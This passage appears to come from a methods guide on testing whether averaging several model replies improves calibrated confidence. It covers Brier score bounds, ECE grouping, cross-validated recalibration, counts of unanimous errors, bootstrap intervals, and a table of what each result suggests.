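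Checking calibration by grouping questions has two weaknesses. Even with 100 questions in a group, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a modest calibration error is hard to detect. Errors in opposite directions also cancel within a group. If a model states 80% on every question when it should state 100% on half of them and 60% on the rest, the group looks perfectly calibrated although every figure is 20 points off.

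The average squared shared error, including the mean bias, can still be bounded. It is at most the Brier score after unlimited repeats, because that score also includes the unpredictability of the outcomes. Apart from sampling error, it is at least the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the groups, because opposite errors within a group can only make that gap smaller. In the same example, with confidence at 92% and accuracy at 70%, the lower limit is 0.22² = 0.0484 and the upper limit is 0.2584. Even the lower limit is 30 times the noise variance, so more repeats are pointless.

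### Comparing the average with its alternatives

Plotting the Brier score, ECE and AUROC against the number of replies averaged shows how much each extra reply helps. The replies can be drawn at random from the ten saved ones, in sets of one, two, three, five and ten, with the smaller draws repeated many times. For a fixed answer, the Brier score is bound to fall on average, so what matters is how far it falls and where it levels off. ECE needs more care because it depends on how the answers are grouped. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) warns that many groups are nearly empty when a model uses only two or three confidence values. Using groups with roughly equal numbers of answers, and trying more than one grouping, helps show whether a change in ECE is real.

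The next step is to compare four versions of the confidence figure: the figure from a single reply, the average, and each of these after recalibration. The recalibration rule must be fitted separately for single replies and for averages, and tested on questions not used to fit it. A common method is to divide the questions into five parts, fit the rule on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. All replies to one question must stay in the same part, or the rule will be tested on outcomes that were also used to fit it.

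Testing an adjustment on the same questions used to fit it can badly exaggerate its benefit. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the average ECE across task types after Platt scaling was 0.043 lower on the fitting questions than on new ones. The gap was 0.108 for isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising series of steps. Using a single adjustment for different kinds of question can also make calibration worse. In the same paper, this raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because some kinds needed higher confidence and others needed lower.

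Fitting a rule can take few labelled questions. *BAS* (2026) found that 50 to 100 were enough for isotonic regression to work well, but results got much worse with 25 or fewer. Comparing two good methods takes more questions because the differences between them are smaller.

An evaluation should report unanimous errors separately, giving the number of questions that got the same wrong answer in every reply, their share of all errors, and their average confidence. It should also give the number of replies per question, because the count depends on it. A wrong answer that a model gives 80% of the time will appear in all of three replies 51% of the time, but in all of fifteen only 3.5% of the time. This check requires the model to answer the question again in each reply. If the answer is fixed and only the confidence estimate is repeated, the closest equivalent is a count of wrong answers that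 got high confidence every time.

The last step is to put an interval around each comparison by resampling whole questions, a method called the bootstrap. Each draw takes *N* questions at random from the original *N*, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each question together. The difference between the two methods is then recalculated. After about 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each draw should use the same questions for both methods, so that differences in difficulty don't obscure differences between the methods.

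If several questions come from the same document or event, it is better to draw whole groups of related questions than individual ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow when there are only a few groups. It also cites research showing that intervals based on the bell curve are unreliable with a few hundred questions or fewer.

### What the results imply for use

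The table lists the main patterns and what a user could do about each. Here, "improvement" means a gain that is large enough to matter and whose interval excludes zero.

| Result of the test | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures are flat after one or two replies | Replies are nearly identical, or their differences carry little information | Use one reply |
| ECE improves, AUROC doesn't, and one recalibrated reply does as well | Averaging mainly moved the figures towards the middle | Recalibrate one reply |
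| AUROC improves, but ECE stays high | Noise disturbed the ranking, and a general bias remains | Use the average to choose answers for checking, and recalibrate it before using it as a probability |
| AUROC improves, but ECE gets worse | The average may be underconfident | Fit a recalibration rule to the average |
| The recalibrated average beats one recalibrated reply | Repetition adds something that recalibration can't | Average up to the point where the curve levels off |
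| The interval includes both a useful gain and a loss | The test is too small | Add questions, not replies |

Caution is needed when a model often repeats the same wrong answer with high confidence, even if everything else improves. Neither averaging nor a single recalibration rule can separate these errors from right answers with the same confidence. The user needs evidence from outside the repeated replies, such as a source document, a calculation or a human check. It also helps to check a random sample of the high-confidence answers in use, not only the doubtful ones. If 100 randomly sampled high-confidence answers contain no errors and the checks are reliable, the true error rate is probably below 3%.
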